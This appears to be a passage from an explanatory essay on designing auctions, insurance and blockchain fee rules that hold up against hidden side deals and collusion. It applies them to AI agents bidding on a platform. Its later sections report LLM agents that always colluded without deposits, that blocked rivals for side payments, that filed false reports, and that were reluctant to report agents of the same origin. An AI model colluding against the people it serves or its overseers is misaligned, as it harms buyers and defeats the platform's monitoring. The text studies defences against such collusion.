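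A complete record cannot be achieved on the open internet. No monitor has the authority to demand records from everyone, agents can change identities, and each party added to a monitor's list deals with others that are not on it. New services also create new channels faster than anyone could catalogue them. Exchanges, banks and blockchains still keep extensive records of the transactions they handle. An investigator who already suspects A and B can search those records for a payment between them, but finding none would not show that A did not pay B.

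## What can rules achieve when some transfers stay unrecorded?

A platform that cannot record every payment can choose rules that still work when some payments are secret. Economists have studied this problem mostly by looking at prices, because people can avoid an official price by trading privately with someone who pays less.

### Prices that survive hidden trades

Suppose the auction platform also sells computing time, at 1 an hour to small firms and 3 an hour to large ones. A small firm can buy extra hours and secretly resell them to a large firm at 2. Each firm gains 1 an hour, and the platform no longer receives the higher price. Bulk discounts fail similarly, because several buyers can have one of them order for all.

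The economist Peter Hammond showed in *Markets as Constraints* (1987) that, in a very large economy, no small group can gain from lying and hidden trades if two conditions hold. Everyone must face the same linear prices for goods they can exchange, meaning that every unit of a good has the same price however many a person buys. People whom the rules cannot tell apart must also have the same choices. Under some further assumptions, only such prices prevent these gains.

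The argument for safety is that when everyone faces the same prices, a secret trade cannot benefit every member of the group making it. If computing time costs everyone 2 an hour, anyone who wanted a different bundle of goods at official prices would already have bought it. A secret trade can therefore benefit someone only if the goods they receive are worth more, at official prices, than those they give up. This cannot be true for every member, because the goods each one receives come from the others.

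*Multilaterally Strategy-Proof Mechanisms in Random Aumann–Hildenbrand Macroeconomies* (Hammond, 1998) extends the result and confirms that only goods people can trade on the side need linear prices. The platform could still charge small firms less for something they cannot pass on, such as technical support for a named account.

The theorem assumes so many participants that no small group can affect prices. In the auction, however, B's withdrawal alone raises the price from 70 to 100. Uniform prices would stop A and B from reselling the platform's computing time, but A could still pay B to withdraw.

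### What side trading rules out

Hidden trades also limit how far a planner can help one group at another's expense. *The Social Costs of Side Trading* (Mariotti, Attar and Salanié, 2019) studies a planner who sells a good to two types of customer and cannot stop either from buying more elsewhere. The customers who want more of the good also cost more to serve, as high-risk people do in insurance.

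Suppose an insurer has equal numbers of low-risk and high-risk customers. A unit of cover costs the insurer 0.1 in expected claims for a low-risk customer and 0.3 for a high-risk one, an average of 0.2. Low-risk customers want 50 units at a price of 0.2, and high-risk customers want 30 more at 0.3. The planner offers everyone the first 50 units at 0.2 and the next 30 at 0.3.

| | Low-risk customer | High-risk customer |
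|---|---|---|
| Units of cover | 50 | 80 |
| Premium | 10 | 19 |
| Expected claims | 5 | 24 |

Premiums and claims both come to 29 for each pair of customers, so the planner breaks even. Each layer of cover sells for the average cost of serving the people who buy it.

Suppose the planner wants to help high-risk customers by selling the second layer at 0.25. This loses 1.5 per high-risk customer, so the planner has to raise the price of the first layer to 0.215. An outside insurer can then offer the first layer at 0.21, attract everyone and make a profit. Helping low-risk customers fails too. If the planner charges 0.35 for the second layer to make the first one cheaper, an outside insurer can sell the second layer at 0.32.

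Mariotti and colleagues prove that exactly one arrangement breaks even and survives side trading. The planner therefore cannot choose how much one type subsidises the other. Except in special cases, the surviving arrangement is also less efficient than one the planner could achieve by monitoring every trade.

Their price per unit rises from 0.2 to 0.3, whereas Hammond's is the same for every unit. This is because their customers make private deals with firms, and a firm's costs depend on who buys. If both types of customer cost the same to serve, the price is again the same for every unit.

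The surviving arrangement needs no record of anyone's trades. Mariotti and colleagues suggest that a state could offer basic health cover at the average price and let private insurers sell the rest. For the auction, their result limits how the platform can fund B's reward. If the platform adds a margin to the price of computing time that is also sold elsewhere, bidders will buy it elsewhere. The platform has to fund the reward by charging for something that bidders can get only there, or from the buyer's savings.

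### Fees that leave nothing to refund

Blockchain designers expect secret deals. A blockchain adds transactions in blocks that each have limited room. Users offer fees for a place, and a block producer, often called a miner, decides which transactions to include. The producer can also add fake transactions and accept private payments.

Roughgarden (2021), in *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, defines an off-chain agreement by what each user bids on the blockchain, which transactions the producer includes, and what each user privately pays the producer or gets back. A fee rule is proof against such agreements if users can bid so that they never pay more than a place in the block is worth to them and no agreement could make the producer and every user better off at once.

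Payments between members of the group don't change its total, because one member's loss is another's gain. A designer can therefore check a rule by ignoring these payments and asking whether the official outcome already gives the group the largest possible total. Burned money does reduce the total, because the blockchain destroys it. The table applies this test to one user and a producer with no costs.

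| Fee rule | Value of a place to the user | Group's total under the rule | Best total with a secret deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| User bids 6 and the producer keeps it | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| User bids 6 and the blockchain burns half | 10 | 7 | Almost 10 |
| Fixed fee of 6, which the producer keeps | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Fixed fee of 6, which the blockchain burns | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Under the second rule, the user can bid almost nothing officially and pay the producer in secret, so hardly any money is burned. Under the third, the official fee is 6, so a user who values a place at 4 should stay out. But the producer can take the fee and secretly return 4, which leaves each of them 2 better off. A secret refund is impossible under the fourth rule because the producer never receives the fee.

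Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, adopted a rule of the fourth kind, EIP-1559, in August 2021. It burns a base fee calculated from earlier blocks, so nobody can lower the fee by changing the current block. The fee rises by up to 12.5% after a full block and falls by up to 12.5% after an empty one. Users can add a tip, which the producer keeps. Roughgarden notes that paying the base fee to the producers of later blocks would work as well as burning it, since the money would still leave the group.

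A burned fee does not solve the auction problem. A and B earn 10 between them if they compete and 40 if B withdraws. If the platform charged the winner a fixed fee of 5 and gave it to charity, those totals would fall to 5 and 35, and A and B would still gain 30 from B's withdrawal. With the buyer included, the group's total gain is 40 whether or not B bids, so the three have no reason to make a secret deal together. Roughgarden's test covers deals that benefit the producer and the users, whereas A and B profit by harming the buyer.

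### What no fee rule can do

Ethereum's rule works less well when demand jumps. When more users are willing to pay the base fee than a block can hold, they compete through tips, and each user's best tip depends on what others offer. Roughgarden conjectured that no rule can always make straightforward bidding best for users, make following the rule best for the block producer, and withstand off-chain agreements at the same time.

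Chung and Shi (2023) used a stricter test, under which even the producer and a single user must be unable to gain by colluding. According to Gafni and Yaish's *Barriers to Collusion-resistant Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (2024), Chung and Shi showed that only a rule that never includes any transaction can pass this test and also make honest bidding best for users.

Gafni and Yaish then settled Roughgarden's original question for rules that involve no chance. For a block with room for one transaction, they again found that only the rule that never includes anything meets all three conditions. Honest bidding is best for users only if the winner's payment depends on the other bids, as when the winner pays the second-highest bid. But a producer can add fake bids to raise that payment. In an example of Roughgarden's, users bid 10, 8 and 3 for three places, and each winner pays the lowest winning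 bid. Without fake bids, the producer earns 9. A fake bid of 8 pushes out the user who bid 3 and raises the producer's earnings to 16. Removing the incentive to add fake bids requires a payment that depends only on the winner's own bid, but users then have a reason to bid less than a place is worth to them.

Rules that involve chance might do better, but Gafni and Yaish prove that no rule that meets the three conditions can be more than 0.842 efficient in the worst case. Efficiency is the total gain to the users and the producer, as a share of what they would gain if the highest bidder always got the place and nothing burned. The proof does not show that any rule reaches 0.842.

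Producers can also use threats. Suppose the base fee is 6 and a user values a place at 10. The producer announces that it will exclude anyone who doesn't privately pay it 3. The user pays, because a gain of 1 is better than nothing. The producer and user together still gain 4, so Roughgarden's test does not detect the problem. *Revisiting the Primitives of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (Ganesh, Thomas and Weinberg, 2024) calls a rule off-chain influence proof if the producer cannot increase its revenue by running a separate auction of this kind.

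Ethereum's rule fails that test. An auction with encrypted bids passes it if the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid and the producer may openly set a minimum price, but that auction does not withstand every deal between the producer and a user. Ganesh and colleagues prove that no useful rule can pass the test and withstand all such deals while keeping honest behaviour best for users and producers, even when blocks have unlimited room.

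In *Beyond Incentive Compatibility*, Zhang, Park and Wu (2026) propose that rules should instead stop people from harming honest participants without also harming themselves. The weaker form of this aim lets colluders profit as long as no honest participant is worse off as a result. They show that a rule with a single producer still cannot meet all four of these requirements, though it can meet any three: honest bidding by users, honest conduct by the producer, revenue for the producer, and protection from coalitions of the producer and users. A committee of at least three producers that computes the result jointly can meet all four, provided that fewer than half of them are dishonest and the rule is partly random.

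### Do these models fit AI agents?

Some assumptions fit AI agents well. Agents can pay each other through channels the platform does not see, and software can make a secret agreement binding. An agent that can easily open new accounts can submit fake bids. The operator of a bidding platform may have interests of its own, as a block producer does. An operator that can decide who takes part could demand a private fee for admission, so the platform should publish its admission rules and let an outsider check them.

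How well the collusion tests fit depends on who owns the agents. Ganesh and colleagues argue that the usual tests suit parties that truly share their profits, such as a company that produces blocks and also submits its own transactions. The tests would also suit two agents with one owner. Agents with different owners have to agree on how to divide the gain, and each may hide what it would accept. A rule that fails the strictest test might therefore still work against A and B.

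The models fit AI agents less well where they assume that everyone maximises money. The experiments by Zeng and Rudzicz and by Cahyono showed that instructions and habit also affect what language models do. Most of the fee models also cover only a single block, while agents on a bidding platform may meet every day.

Enforcement is also harder for a bidding platform than for a blockchain, which can collect and burn a fee automatically because it records both the fee and the transaction. The platform has to judge whether a supplier delivered the service and whether a bidder withdrew honestly, and no automatic rule can settle either question from the bid log.

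### Why would a party report its own contract?

Sometimes a hidden contract endangers one of its parties, who then has a reason to report it. Leitner, in *Inducing Agents to Report Hidden Trades*, gives the example of a bank that buys protection against a borrower's default. The seller can afford to pay if the bank is its only customer, but it could secretly sell the same protection to many banks and then fail to pay any of them.

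Leitner's solution is an intermediary that cannot see the contracts but lets customers report them. The intermediary limits how many contracts each seller may have and names the sellers who have reached the limit. If a customer does not report a contract, the seller can sell one contract over the limit.

The limit on a seller's contracts has to be exactly right. Suppose a seller loses future business worth 10 if it defaults, and gains 4 from each contract it never intended to honour. Defaulting on two contracts would gain it 8, less than it would lose, but defaulting on three would gain it 12. The right limit is therefore two. A customer who fails to report a contract lets the seller reach three, and the seller will then default. With a limit of three, sellers would default even if every customer reported. With a limit of one, an unreported contract would bring the total only to two, so customers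 could safely save themselves the trouble of reporting.

In Leitner's model, each seller needs only one contract, so honest sellers never reach the limit. The intermediary must also keep secret the exact number of contracts each seller has. If customers could see that a seller already had one, they would suspect it of planning to default and would refuse to deal with it. The effective limit would then be one, and customers would stop reporting.

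The scheme works even when two parties agree not to report, because each then has a reason to cheat the other. But Leitner points out that this depends on the pair being unable to take money from anyone else. A and B take their money from the buyer, so hiding the deal does not put B at risk, and a registry would not reveal the deal.

A registry could still help the platform by recording honest contracts. If A promises B part of its capacity as a subcontract, B has a reason to register the deal in case A promises the same capacity to others. Once honest firms routinely register their subcontracts, an unregistered one between a winner and a bidder that withdrew will stand out.

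### Paying agents to betray each other

When collusion does not endanger the colluders, the platform can reward them for exposing it. In *Breaking the Secret*, every agent pays an honesty deposit when it joins, and the first colluder to report a planned scheme receives the deposits of the others. Reporters stay anonymous but must put up a second deposit of the same size, which they lose if the report proves false. A report that arrives after the damage has begun earns nothing, so an agent cannot profit from the scheme first and collect the reward later.

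In the auction, this would save the buyer money. If A and B each deposit 30 and *k* is 0.9, B receives 30 for reporting A's offer but at most 27 for accepting it. The reward comes from A's deposit, not the buyer's savings. If A expects B to report, it will not make the offer. The main drawback is that every bidder has money tied up, which is hardest on small firms.

The paper tested the idea in a simulation with ten agents and 1,000 tasks that paid 100 each. In each run, two to five agents could collude by taking the best tasks for themselves or physically blocking other agents. The agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 or DeepSeek-V3.2.

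Without a deposit, the agents always colluded. With the models' randomness turned off, a deposit of 1,000 stopped Gemini agents from colluding, while DeepSeek agents needed 2,000. With randomness turned up, collusion came close to zero in all three models only with deposits of 3,000 to 4,000. These deposits are large, since an honest agent in the simulation took in about 7,000.

The theory requires even larger deposits. To deter two agents that might take over all the work, each deposit must equal the profit on half of all tasks, which is 500 tasks here. An honest agent completed about 70. Unless costs used up nearly all of the 100 paid per task, the deposits that worked were far below this worst-case amount.

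Removing anonymity or the reward weakened the scheme:

| Part removed | Model and deposit | Collusion with the full scheme | Collusion without that part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | DeepSeek, 1,000 | 63% | 85% |
| Reward | GPT-5.4, 500 | 53% | 67% |

Without the reward, collusion among DeepSeek agents rose again once the deposit passed 3,000, and it reached 53% at 4,000. This is hard to reconcile with agents that simply weigh gains against losses, because a larger penalty should not make collusion more attractive to them.

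The platform cannot rely on output to detect collusion, because collusion does not always reduce it. The share of tasks completed fell from 70.5% to 62.3% when two agents blocked others, but rose slightly, to 71.7%, when two agents took the best tasks for themselves. With reporting, completion returned to about 70.5% in every case, but those runs included a whistleblower by design, so they do not show how often an agent would choose to report.

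In a small test with real robots, two robotic arms competed to collect two blocks, and a robotic car could move around them. The left arm offered the car a side payment, a share of its profit, for blocking the right arm. The car also invited the arms to bid against each other for its help. After the researchers introduced deposits and rewards, the agents refused to collude, and several looked for chances to report. The paper gives no rates for these episodes, so they show only that such behaviour can occur.

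### Where reporting rewards fail

The scheme hides a reporter among all ten agents, but that gives B little protection if A made its offer only to B, because A then knows who reported it. A can refuse to deal with B again. If B expects 15 from each auction and each auction has a 0.9 chance of being followed by another, the relationship is worth 150 to B. B would not give that up for a deposit of 30.

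False reports are a second danger. The reporting deposit deters them only if the platform is good at recognising them. An agent that falsely accuses one other agent gains one deposit if the platform accepts the report and loses one if it doesn't, so lying is profitable when the chance of acceptance is above a half. An agent that falsely accuses four others gains four deposits if the platform accepts the report and still loses only one if it doesn't, so lying is profitable when the chance is above a fifth. In the simulation, agents that made false reports ended up with about 6,000, compared with 7,000 for honest ones, but the platform rejected the false reports.

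*Breaking the Secret* checks a report by watching whether the accused agents then do what the reporter predicted. This would work badly in the auction, where B could accuse A of paying it to withdraw and then withdraw to make the accusation look true. The platform would need evidence of A's own conduct, such as a signed offer or a payment.

Colluders can also require deposits from each other, which they forfeit if they report. The paper relies on anonymity to defeat this, but anonymity again offers little protection when there are only two colluders. The paper acknowledges that its scheme may be weaker against irrational agents or strong coordination outside the platform.

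It also assumes that the agents are independent. If one company owns both A and B, it gains nothing when B reports A, because B's reward comes out of A's deposit. Weaker ties also reduce the reward's value. If B values each unit that A gains or loses at half a unit of its own, a deposit of 30 is worth only 15 to B as a reward, and the deposit needed to keep B honest rises from 27 to 54.

Agents from the same developer may be reluctant to report each other even without a financial tie. A reward for reporting might have little effect on agents with a common aim, like the OpenAI agents that METR studied, although nobody offered those agents a reward. A platform could run simulated auctions in which one agent makes another an offer, and measure how often agents built on the same model report the offer.

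### Shrinking the stake

The reward that keeps B honest is *kS*, so a smaller stake reduces it just as less efficient payments do. The buyer can often reduce the stake without knowing anything about hidden channels.

The buyer can limit how much a supplier's withdrawal raises the price by lowering the most it will pay. If it announces a limit of 80 instead of 100, B's withdrawal raises the price by only 10. But the lower limit could leave the buyer without service if both suppliers are more expensive than expected. If their costs were 85 and 90, for example, neither could meet the new limit, whereas under the old one the buyer would have paid 90 and saved 10.

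A posted price removes this stake. If the buyer offers 75 and will not negotiate, it pays 75 whether or not B takes part. Roughgarden notes the same property in Ethereum's fee rule. When a block has room for everyone willing to pay the base fee, the fee works like a posted price, and users gain nothing by coordinating their bids.

A might still pay B to stand aside, because both would want the contract at 75. But the buyer's price would not change, and the work would still go to the cheaper supplier. The deal would meet the weaker aim that Zhang and colleagues set, because A and B would profit without harming anyone else.

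More bidders help in a different way, by forcing A to divide its side payment. Suppose C can supply the service for 75, and the buyer rewards whichever losing bidder makes the lowest genuine offer. If only B withdraws, C keeps the price at 75, so A has to buy off both to reach 100. Each could collect the reward by staying when the other withdraws, so A has to offer each at least that much. A has only 30 to spend, of which 27 arrives, or 13.5 for each rival. A reward of 13.5 is therefore enough to prevent the deal, and the buyer pays it only once.

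| Rule, with a *k* of 0.9 | Price with honest bidding | Reward needed | Buyer's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bidders, limit of 100 | 70 | 27 | 97 |
| Three bidders, limit of 100 | 70 | 13.5 | 83.5 |
| Two bidders, limit of 80 | 70 | 9 | 79 |
| Posted price of 75 | 75 | 0 | 75 |
| Three bidders, limit of 80 | 70 | 4.5 | 74.5 |

The third bidder has to be independent. If A's principal secretly controls C, A only has to buy off B, and C can collect the reward. So the platform needs to check who owns each bidder, which is easier than recording everything the bidders buy and sell.

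The buyer needs some knowledge of costs to choose the limit or the posted price. It could use prices from earlier auctions, as Ethereum uses earlier blocks, but suppliers could then try to influence future prices. If A and B both refused to work for 75, the buyer might offer 90 next time. Roughgarden describes a similar temptation for block producers, who could leave blocks partly empty to bring down the base fee. Each producer would prefer that the others leave the space empty, so such a scheme is hard to sustain among many producers. Two suppliers that meet every month could sustain one more easily, so the buyer should base its price on contracts for which neither of them has bid.
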